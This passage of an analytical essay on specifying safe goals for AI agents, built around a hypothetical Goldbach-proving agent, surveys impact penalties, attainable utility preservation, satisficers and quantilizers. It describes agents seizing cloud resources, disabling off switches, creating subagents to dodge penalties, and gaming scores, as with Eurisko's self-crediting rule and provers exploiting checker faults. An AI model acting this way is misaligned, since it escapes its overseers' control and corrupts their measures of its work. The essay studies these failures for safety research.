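Suppose the agent can search on its own machines, which uses 1 unit of resources and has a 0.03 chance of finding a proof, or take over a cloud provider, which uses 20 units and has a 0.5 chance. If k, the penalty per unit, is above 0.03, both plans have negative expected utility and the agent does nothing. If k is below about 0.0247, it takes over the cloud provider. It searches on its own machines, as the programmer wants, only if k is in the narrow range between these values.

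If the honest search has only a 0.02 chance of success, no value of k makes it the best plan. The agent does nothing while k is above 0.025 and takes over the cloud provider as soon as k falls below that. In general, the honest search can be best for some value of k only if it yields more probability of success per unit of resources than the takeover does. It may not meet this condition for a very hard conjecture, because a small effort has almost no chance of success.

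Testing k on easier problems doesn't help much. If the agent can prove a textbook theorem with probability 0.9 on its own machines and 0.99 with the cloud provider's, it behaves honestly for any k between about 0.005 and 0.9. A programmer who settles on 0.01 after a thousand such theorems will see no trouble until she gives the agent Goldbach's conjecture, where the probabilities are 0.03 on its own machines and 0.5 with the provider's. The takeover is then worth 0.3 to the agent and the honest search 0.02.

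Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn about the same jump. They consider starting with a penalty so large that the AI does nothing and then lowering it step by step. The AI might stay inactive for a million steps and then become dangerous at the next one, without ever having been useful.

### Armstrong's reduced impact

Armstrong and Levinstein's own proposal has the form U = V − kR, but R measures how much the AI changes the world in any important way. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never started. To make that world a real possibility, they send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. One version of the penalty is

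R = max_v |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|

where v is a complete set of values for millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure these variables. The AI estimates them, and the hope is that it can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. Since the variables describe the world, the penalty doesn't depend on whether the AI or a helper disturbs them.

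Using probabilities also keeps the AI from being paralyzed by effects it can't predict. If it serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, it may swing a close election, but it couldn't have predicted this, so the two probabilities stay about the same and R stays low.

A proof of Goldbach's conjecture is itself a large and predictable change. Newspapers would report it, and it might affect how people fund and regulate AI. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that for visible achievements there may be no safe value of k, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

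One proposal is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty, R. A backup device prints random text if the AI never starts, and R compares only worlds in which the same message was produced. This discourages the AI from affecting the world by any other route, but it does not limit the message's effect on its readers. That may be acceptable for a formal proof that only a checker reads, but it is much riskier for a letter to the programmer.

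Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest comparing only worlds in which the task succeeded. If an AI has to pick the best stock out of a thousand, a random device would succeed with probability 1/1000, so a world with a lucky pick isn't very strange. The AI must leave the world looking like that one. This method fails for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. If the only acceptable proof has 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 50, a random text matches it with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹. They don't want the chance of success without the AI to be too low, because a low-impact world is safe only if the world it resembles is ordinary.

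One proposed scheme has two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each AI's utility function counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI expects to have little impact, but when both run, the laser hits the asteroid and saves the Earth. The scheme fails if either AI can detect that the other is running. It also suits mathematics less well than coordinates, because half a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would still attract attention, which is itself an impact.

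### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid listing variables. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. The agent gets a set of auxiliary goals besides its main one, and it scores an action a in state s by

r(s, a) − k · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

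Here r is the reward for the main task and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Dividing by the sum at the end keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the Goldbach agent has two auxiliary goals and could score 4 and 6 on them if it does nothing now. Seizing a data center would raise these scores to 9 and 11, since it would help with almost any goal. The changes sum to 10, and dividing by 4 + 6 gives 1. With k = 0.67, the seizure lowers the agent's score by 0.67, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a proof by more than 0.67. An hour of thinking that shifts each value by 0.05 lowers the score by only 0.0067.

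The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off can pursue hardly any goal afterward, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it could achieve. A penalty for losses alone would not apply to that increase.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent could move in one of four directions or stay put. The auxiliary goals were random and contained no information about which side effects to avoid. The comparison included an ordinary learner with no penalty, several weakened versions of AUP, and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes the agent for losing the ability to reach states of the world.

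| Situation | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A crate blocks the way | Pushing it into a corner for good | Ordinary learner |
| A person paces across the path | Bumping into the person | Ordinary learner |
| The agent is about to be switched off | Disabling the switch | Ordinary learner, relative reachability, and AUP without a world model, with the starting state as baseline, or with a penalty for losses only |
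| A vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt | Saving it for the reward, then putting it back | Relative reachability, and AUP with "never acted" as baseline |
| A pallet moves toward a person | Stopping the pallet | AUP with the starting state as baseline |

The full version passed all five tests, but it had a perfect model of each grid and could look nine steps ahead, which no agent working on Goldbach's conjecture could do for the real world. More surprisingly, random goals worked, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together.

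In most of the test grids, reaching the target square ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. The penalty for this was exactly k, and the reward was 1, so the agent never finished the task when k was above 1. When k was very small, it pushed the crate into the corner again. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering k until the agent becomes effective. That works if useful behavior appears before harmful behavior as k falls, which was true of the crate but not of the search with a 0.02 chance.

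### Helpers that the penalty misses

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Naiff and Goel explain Armstrong's objection that the agent can get around such a penalty by creating a subagent. The Goldbach agent could build a helper that takes over a data center and searches for a proof, but refuses every other request from the agent. Since the agent can't redirect the helper, its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals barely changes. The formula doesn't apply to the helper's later actions because they aren't the agent's.

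The objection holds only if building the helper doesn't change the agent's own abilities much and the agent doesn't control the helper once it starts. Naiff and Goel think these conditions are easy to meet, and they add that the agent could get the same result by persuading a human. A penalty on losses, such as relative reachability, doesn't have this loophole, because a helper can't restore an ability the agent has lost simply by acting in its place. But such a penalty lets the agent grow more powerful, and a powerful enough agent can do great damage while keeping all its options open. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables avoids the problem by describing the world without reference to any agent, but it needs billions of variables.

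One recent reply, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), ranks the penalty above the task. It combines five utility terms with weights so far apart that a gain on a lower term can't make up for a loss on a higher one. From highest to lowest, the terms are deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact term adapts AUP to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. It compares the expected values of several auxiliary functions after the agent's action with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

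These auxiliary functions score states of the world, so their values could change because of a helper if one of them is sensitive to what the helper does. But the one-round version compares only the next step, and a helper may do nothing suspicious until later. Nayebi claims a further theorem, for agents that act over many rounds and create other agents, that bounds the probability of a safety violation when the agent has learned its utility terms with small errors. Even if that theorem removes the loophole, the strict ranking acts like a very high k. If every search for a proof slightly changes some auxiliary value, an agent that ranks low impact above the task could prefer not to search.

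Another reply adjusts k during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that AUP offers no principled way to choose k for a desired level of safety. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and penalize an action when its scores differ from those of a safe default. After each step, they set

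new k = old k + η · (loss − α)

where loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate, and η controls the size of the adjustment. They prove that the average loss ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

One test of this used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which people have labeled unethical actions. In one game, the agent without a penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The agent with the 15% target scored about as many points as the agent without a penalty. In a programming test, weaker models kept a stronger model's rate of deliberately flawed code close to the chosen targets.

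For the Goldbach agent, a guarantee about the average rate of harm is the wrong kind of guarantee. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, one harmful act raises k by 0.09 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel the increase from one harmful act, and a long run of them lowers k until the penalty no longer restrains the agent. Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also needs a default action known to be safe and someone to notice the harm.

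### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The programmer could leave resources out of the utility function and limit how hard the agent tries. A satisficer accepts any plan that meets a threshold, say a 0.9 chance of a proof. This prevents endless rechecking, because an agent that is 99.9% sure of its proof can stop. But the rule doesn't distinguish between plans that meet the threshold. A quiet research program with a 0.91 chance passes, and so does seizing every hospital computer for a 0.999 chance. The agent may adopt whichever plan it considers first. Building a maximizer to find the proof also passes, and this plan may be easy to find because the maximizer works out the details.

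The problem is worse for hard conjectures. If modest research has a 0.03 chance of success, a success threshold of 0.9 allows only extreme plans. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 allows modest research, but the extreme plans still pass. The programmer also can't choose such a threshold without knowing roughly how hard the conjecture is.

SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximizing agents, acknowledges that an agent told to reach a minimum value may still maximize. In its basic design, the agent instead tries to make an expected value equal to a target, called an aspiration. At each step, the agent picks one action that it expects to fall short of the target and one that it expects to exceed it, then chooses between them at random. If the target is a 0.5 chance of a proof and two research plans have chances of 0.3 and 0.6, it picks the better plan two-thirds of the time, which makes the overall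 chance 0.5. The project has proved that the expected value will equal the target if the agent's world model is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected values it could achieve.

Meeting the target exactly in expectation doesn't make the agent safe. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that must restore the Earth's average temperature and does so in expectation by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A Goldbach agent could similarly toss a coin and seize all the hospital computers if it lands heads.

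According to SatisfIA, a moderate target gives the designer more choice. Usually only one policy, or very few, maximizes a quantity, while many reach a moderate target, so the designer can pick among them using separate safety criteria. Finding good criteria is difficult, though. In one example, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick up to six a day. A criterion meant to keep its remaining target moderate makes it pick six apples on each of the first two days. Another, meant to keep each day's harvest moderate, makes it pick none for four days and then rush. Adding the two criteria together still makes it pick six on the first day. The project attributes these results to using criteria that consider only one step ahead, and it is working on criteria that consider more.

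A satisficer might still build a maximizer with this approach. SatisfIA notes that its agents would need a rule against causing others to maximize, but leaves this outside the project's scope. It also assumes that people write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from anything the agent learns, so its guarantees don't apply to a prover made from a single large neural network.

### Quantilizers

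Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the agent by tying its choices to behavior people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it as a safer alternative to maximizers. The designer supplies a fraction q and a distribution D over actions, such as the plans human mathematicians would come up with. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of D. With q = 0.1, it draws a random plan from the best 10%. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions in D.

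Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this useful. Keeping only the top fraction q means dividing the probabilities of the remaining actions by q so that they add up to 1. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

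Σₐ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ D(a) · h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If mathematicians' plans lead to a disaster once in a billion cases, the plans of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 do so at most once in ten million. This bound holds even if nobody specifies in advance what counts as a disaster, an advantage that none of the resource penalties can offer.

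The same calculation also bounds the chance of success. If an action drawn from the trusted distribution produces a proof with probability p, the quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q. For an exercise with p = 0.05, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds at most half the time. For Goldbach's conjecture, p might be 10⁻²⁰. With q = 0.01, the chance of a proof is then at most 10⁻¹⁸, so the agent is safe but useless.

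To have an even chance of a proof, the agent would need a q of at most 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which would make the bound on harm at least 5 × 10¹⁹ times the trusted rate. Even if that rate is one in a billion, the bound on the probability of harm is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The programmer can get both a useful guarantee and a good chance of success only if trusted behavior is much less likely to cause a disaster than to solve the problem. That is plausible for exercises, but not for a conjecture that has been open since 1742.

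The guarantee also depends on what counts as one action. If the agent chooses each day from the best tenth of that day's options, each day can multiply the likelihood of a sequence of choices by ten, so twenty days can multiply it by 10²⁰. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy, so the calculation need not be much harder than ordinary optimization. The p/q limit still applies when the agent draws a whole plan at once.

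Carey found that quantilization gives a better guarantee than the alternatives when the factors that matter to the designer and are missing from the written goal can make an action much worse but only a limited amount better. If those factors can also make actions better without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

He then trained quantilizers on human play in three simple games where the written goal differed from the real one. In pinball, for instance, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which he counted against it. The quantilizers did better on the real goal than agents trained to maximize the written one in all three games. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of them, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. They clearly beat imitation only in a hopping task, with q = 0.01. These quantilizers were neural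 networks that only approximated the definition, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

A programmer who wants more than a 10⁻¹⁸ chance could replace the mathematicians' plans with a strong AI prover's, which might have a much higher p. But the guarantee would then depend on how often the prover does harm when nobody optimizes its choices. If it edits definitions or exploits faults in the checker, as Meituan's prover did, the quantilizer can select those outputs as readily as real proofs.

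## Can the goal of doing good mathematics be written down?

Penalties, targets and quantilizers all require that somebody has already chosen the conjecture. Mathematicians spend much of their time deciding what to work on. They drop or alter problems, invent new definitions, and consider only a tiny share of true statements worth proving. A programmer who wants an agent to do mathematics in this wider sense needs a utility function for theorems nobody has thought of yet.

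### Counting theorems

She could score the number of theorems the agent proves, using the proof checker to determine which texts count. This looks as exact as the goal of proving Goldbach's conjecture, but there are infinitely many theorems like 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, each with a short proof. The agent will print these sums until it runs out of memory and never try a hard problem.

Banning sums doesn't help much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes a source of worthless theorems that grows even faster. If A and B are theorems, so is "A and B". Joining every pair from the previous round turns k theorems into roughly k², then k⁴, then k⁸, so ten theorems become about 100 million in three rounds. The programmer could count only theorems with long proofs, but the agent could still meet that requirement by multiplying thousand-digit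 numbers.

A count with no upper limit also breaks the expected-utility formula. Suppose the agent thinks a machine will show it 2 proofs with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected count, so the total is infinite.

An agent could avoid this by giving large counts much smaller probabilities, but an agent like AIXI can't. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved this under three conditions:

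- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. AIXI's weights, which depend on program length, meet this condition.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can read a finite beginning of the agent's perceptions and guarantee a minimum utility whatever comes later, and that there is no limit to how high these guarantees can go.

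The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, it is always undefined.

The number of valid proofs shown on the agent's screen meets the last two conditions. Once the screen has shown 1,000 of them, the count is at least 1,000 whatever happens next. De Blanc's proof uses a variant of the busy beaver function. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. For each program that sets a new record, there is an environment that shows the agent at least as many proofs as the number the program prints, whatever the agent does. The probabilities of these environments shrink only at a computable rate, so the count multiplied by the probability is at least 1 for infinitely many of them. Since a count is never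 negative, every action has infinite expected utility, and the agent can't prefer research to doing nothing.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, as in the world version of the Goldbach goal. The utility function could also be uncomputable. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, whose expected utility is always finite. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), showed for a simpler setting that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

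The programmer could therefore use U = 1 − 2^(−n) for n theorems. This bounded function makes the formula work, but the agent reaches a utility of 0.999 by proving ten trivial sums. A bounded utility function can also leave an agent without a best plan, like the agent that always gained from another day of preparation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires utility functions to be continuous for this reason.

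### Measures of a theorem's worth

The programmer needs a measure of how much a theorem is worth. Barkeshli and colleagues note that, unlike in most AI tasks, nobody knows which objective to optimize in mathematical discovery. Rewarding an agent for reaching anything new works well when it is learning to solve a maze, but not in mathematics, where almost everything new is dull.

Douglas Lenat tried writing the standards by hand in the 1970s. His Automated Mathematician, or AM, used his rules to give concepts and tasks numerical scores, and worked on whatever scored highest. It came up with the definition of prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorization into primes. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) points out that AM didn't try to prove its conjectures. It judged them by its rules and by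 the examples it had collected.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also write new rules, and it scored rules by how much they had contributed. Lenat reported that one new rule soon reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko stored these credits in memory that its rules could edit, so a rule could raise its score without doing any mathematics.

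A formula that refers only to statements and proofs leaves no such record to edit. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest the ratio

E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

where l(P) is the length of the statement P and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its shortest proof. Fermat's Last Theorem does well because it takes one line to state and, as far as anyone knows, a very long argument to prove. But so does a statement of the trillionth digit of pi, which also fits on one line and probably has no short proof. An agent that maximizes E could spend its life calculating remote digits.

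*Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024) proposes scoring a library of theorems. A library is good if its description is short and many provable statements follow from it within a set number of steps. A new theorem's value is how much it improves the library's score. The rule a + b = b + a does well because it takes only a few symbols and immediately implies 5 + 3 = 3 + 5 and infinitely many similar facts. A list of individual sums does badly because each one adds length and makes few other statements easier to reach. Joining many theorems with "and" doesn't help, since the combined theorem is about as long as the separate ones.

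The difficulty comes from the phrase "many provable statements". Most provable statements are junk, like the endless conjunctions, so a theorem that gives quick access to a lot of junk could score higher than one about primes. The programmer can give more weight to the statements that matter, but then she has to know which ones matter. *Compression is all you need* (2026) develops related measures of mathematical interest. It says that one of them will likely need tuning to avoid trivial results, such as putting all the weight on the axioms, and that a systematic comparison with human judgment remains to be done.

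Bengio and Whitammer report no experiment, and they acknowledge that their measure is infeasible to compute directly. They suggest that it may be enough to count how often other proofs use a theorem. That would work for a library that other people write, but an agent that writes its own proofs could inflate a theorem's score by citing it in every one.

They also suggest that useful theorems are often surprising, and that an agent could measure its uncertainty about a statement before looking for a proof. An agent that is 99% sure of Goldbach's conjecture would expect to gain about 0.08 bits of information from settling it. An agent with no idea whether the trillionth binary digit of pi is 0 or 1 would expect to gain a full bit from finding out, so the digit scores about twelve times as high as the conjecture on this measure.

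### Programs that set their own problems

Another approach is to reward the agent for conjectures that it finds hard but can still prove. Endless sums then stop earning reward, because the agent gets better at them. Poesia and colleagues built a system called Minimo on this principle. It starts with only the axioms of a subject and an untrained language model. The model writes conjectures, searches for proofs and trains on the results. Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by how unlikely the model was to choose the steps of the proof it found. It labels the theorems with the least likely 10% of proofs as hard, then prompts the model for more like them.

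They ran it for five rounds of 200 conjectures each in logic, arithmetic and group theory. The conjectures became harder and the model became better at proving them. It also improved on theorems that people had chosen, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches formal proofs. In group theory, the average proof of a conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9.

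Minimo made its conjectures harder mostly by making them longer. An early one was e = e, where e is the element that changes nothing when you multiply by it. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that, for every g in the group, if e = (g⁻¹)² then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Its proof takes nine steps, but the conjecture has almost no content because multiplying by e has no effect. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the fixed library. Minimo can't add lemmas or definitions, so it has no short way to state anything deep. A growing library might help, but the objective would still reward padding whenever it made a proof harder to find.

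Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, argue that how interesting mathematics is may be difficult to optimize directly and may instead emerge from several simpler pressures. They tested this on a historical example. Leonhard Euler noticed that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2 (for a cube, 8 − 12 + 6). The formula fails for shapes with holes, and explaining why led mathematicians to an algebraic way of counting holes.

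The system has two agents. The first looks at data about surfaces and proposes formulas. It earns its largest reward when a prover accepts a formula, and a small reward for longer statements. The second, called the skeptic, controls which surfaces the first agent sees and loses as much as the first agent gains from an accepted formula. Neither agent gets a reward for finding the Euler characteristic or the algebraic count of holes.

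In the experiment closest to Euler's situation, the full system connected the two ideas. Euler's number appeared in 2.5% of its statements and the hole count in 5.7%. Of the statements it proved, 12.7% used at least one of the two ideas, compared with 7.0% without a reward for provability and 5.9% without the skeptic. The formula-finding software on its own produced 750 statements without finding either idea.

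This supports the claim that the pressures work better together, but people still made many of the choices. They supplied the surfaces and the quantities the agent could use in its formulas, and they knew which answer would be interesting. They also had to block some degenerate statements by hand. For example, they discouraged formulas that hold for every surface in the data, because such a formula can be provable without distinguishing one surface from another. In a new subject, nobody would know in advance which 5% of the statements to keep.

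The programmer could ask a judge instead. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 read a published paper and propose one new conjecture. In half of the runs, the model first had to map how theorems in the surrounding literature build on one another, for example by weakening an assumption. Three language models then compared the conjectures from the two kinds of run for 30 papers. Excluding ties, they preferred the conjectures made with the map 63% of the time. They rated those conjectures higher for significance and ambition, but found the ones made without the map more plausible in 68% of comparisons, again excluding ties.

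In a blind comparison, a mathematician who had written 12 of the papers preferred the map's conjecture for 8 of them and agreed with the models' majority on 9. These numbers are small, and the models' overall preference was no longer statistically significant when Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each paper as one observation. Nobody has proved any of the conjectures.

They also warn that language models may favor conjectures that merely sound ambitious. The comparison was only a test, but if a programmer used the verdicts as a utility function, the agent would have a reason to write grand and improbable claims. Rewarding provability as well would push it back toward routine consequences of known results, so the programmer would have to decide how to weigh the two. Models also aren't especially good at judging interest. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Gu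 and Krenn in which GPT-4o would rank a research idea that experts found interesting above one that they didn't about two times in three. The author scores theorems with a weighted set of hand-chosen features, and doesn't expect any single, cleanly defined quantity to capture interest.

### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic described how an employee, Jarred Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions took 31 million output tokens, the word fragments a language model writes.

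Leaving aside the zeros at the negative even numbers, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros have real part 1/2. Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining recent work by several number theorists with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. This didn't settle the hypothesis, which says that all of these zeros have real part 1/2.

Even a figure of 100% wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because 100% of an infinite set can still leave exceptions. For example, only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are squares, and the share approaches zero as the range grows. In this sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

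Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the argument and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude and another employee produced a formal proof in Lean, which passes comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a trusted copy of the theorem. This is strong evidence that the result is correct, although somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's.

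In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed a real new idea, which this result seemed to provide. He also said he saw no way for any of these approaches to reach the hypothesis itself.

The utility function that gives 1 for a proof or disproof of the hypothesis and 0 for anything else assigns 0 to the new bound. An agent with that function would have used all 31 million tokens on whichever approach was most likely to settle the hypothesis, even if its chance of success was one in a billion, and would have had no reason to write up the bound.

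Sumner's request was looser than that. He asked for an attempt, and 650 failed ideas count as one. Accounts of what came next differ slightly. Scientific American writes that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a similar question, while Anthropic calls the result an unintended byproduct of the original request. Either way, changing the question seems more like good sense than disobedience. Mathematicians often do this when they are stuck on a problem, and most people who ask for work on the Riemann hypothesis would be glad to have the bound. Nobody presented the bound as a proof of the hypothesis, so Sumner could see what he had received and decide whether he wanted it.

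Writing this freedom into a utility function is harder. If the programmer also gives credit for "progress on a related problem", the agent can earn it by raising 41.6% to 41.6001%, or by checking one more zero by computer. Minimo contains a crude version of the same freedom. When it fails to prove its goal but proves another statement along the way, it trains on that statement as if it had been the goal. This helped a great deal, and without it the system drifted back to easy conjectures. But a utility function that worked this way would give an agent full credit for whatever it happened to prove. Bengio and Whitammer describe how mathematicians add assumptions to a conjecture that is too hard or replace it with something more general, and they say that how to formalize such changes is an open question.

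In Claude's case, experts judged the new question worthwhile after they had seen the answer. A single success that a company chose to publish can't show how often the model would pick a question worth answering. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the specific problems people give it. Evidence of that ability doesn't establish what goal, if any, guided the model's choice of question.

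### What a proof nobody can follow leaves out

The geometer William Thurston thought that counting theorems was the wrong way to measure even human mathematicians. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), he argued that their job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs are one means of doing so. He gave his own career as evidence. As a young man he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a dense style that assumed a lot of background, and other mathematicians began to leave the field, partly because they thought he was finishing it off, which left fewer people who could use or extend his theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others learn his way of thinking.

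In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map (the four color theorem) by having a computer check a very large number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

AI systems now write much longer proofs. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, they have contributed hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean to formal proofs of the prime number theorem and of results on sphere packing in higher dimensions. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Nobody will read these formal proofs, but that does little harm because mathematicians had already proved all of these theorems in prose that specialists can follow. The formal versions make the results more certain.

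If the only proof of Goldbach's conjecture were 13 million lines of Lean, people would know that the conjecture is true, provided it was stated correctly in Lean and the checker was sound. They could stop looking for a counterexample and use the conjecture to prove other theorems. But they wouldn't know which idea made the proof work, or whether the same idea would settle a similar question about primes. Someone with a slightly different problem would have to start again or have the machine try to prove it.

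Such a proof would still be useful raw material. Researchers could find out which earlier theorems it relies on, look for lemmas it uses repeatedly, and try to shorten it. Much of a proof's length depends on definitions. Barkeshli and colleagues cite a finding that the longest proof in Lean's main library takes about 600 lines, but would take about 10¹⁰⁴ with every definition and lemma expanded into basic terms. People can read the short version only because they already know the concepts in it. A machine may have useful concepts that nobody has learned yet, so its proof could have a clear structure and still look like noise to people.

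How easy a proof is to understand depends on the reader as well as the text, which makes it hard to score. If the programmer limits the proof to 100 pages, the agent can define dense abbreviations until it fits. If she asks readers whether they understand the proof, the agent can score well with a persuasive explanation that makes them think they understand it when they don't.

An examination would be harder to game. Barkeshli and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman as saying that he didn't understand what he couldn't reproduce. The programmer could ask readers to reconstruct the argument without the text, or to adapt it to a theorem they haven't seen. The agent could still coach them for the questions it expects, or choose readers who already know most of the answer. To prevent that, she would have to control who takes the examination and keep the questions secret from the agent,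 neither of which a proof checker can do.

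## How far do these examples carry over to goals about the world?

Goldbach's conjecture is an unusually convenient goal for three reasons. The programmer can state exactly what counts as success, because Check(s, G) is a mathematical function. She can test a result with little computation by running a proof checker. And the agent can deliver its result as text, so it can do the whole job while confined to one computer. Most goals lack at least one of these features, and several well-known examples in AI safety differ from the conjecture mainly in the features they lack.

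### Diamonds and changing physics

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that, given an enormous but physical computer, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because it has a precise chemical definition. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured along each atom's own path.

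Even this short definition seems to have been wrong at first. A reader, Malcolm Ocean, quoted it with three neighbors instead of four and asked whether that was a mistake. Each carbon atom in graphite bonds to three others, so a machine with that goal would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

With the right number, the programmer doesn't have to convey any complicated human preference, but the problem is still extremely hard. Yudkowsky concludes that the difficulty of giving machines values doesn't come only from the complexity of human values. He also considers an easier version, in which the agent runs outside the universe, as AIXI does, and nothing in the universe predicts its choices. The main remaining difficulty is finding the diamond in the agent's model of the world.

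*Ontology identification* explains why this is hard. AIXI's candidate programs only have to predict its inputs. One of them may contain a model of every atom, but no general rule can find the atoms in its code. So suppose a programmer in 1900 restricts the agent to programs that simulate universes of indivisible atoms. These programs represent each carbon atom as the number 6 followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

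The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its candidate universes has this physics. Its best remaining explanation is a universe of indivisible atoms containing a gigantic computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond outside that simulation. It won't value anything we would call a diamond, and it isn't clear what the agent would do.

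A sensible person who learned about nuclei would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons. *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula for doing it in general.

Peter de Blanc, who also proved the theorem about unbounded utility functions, had studied small cases in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model of the world and its utility function refers to things that the new model doesn't contain. For models with finitely many states, de Blanc suggested looking for a pair of maps, one from the old states to the new ones and one back, that preserve as well as possible what the agent would observe and what its actions would do. If the backward map sends a new state s′ to an old state s with probability ψ(s | s′),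 the new utility function is

U_new(s′) = Σ_s ψ(s | s′) · U_old(s)

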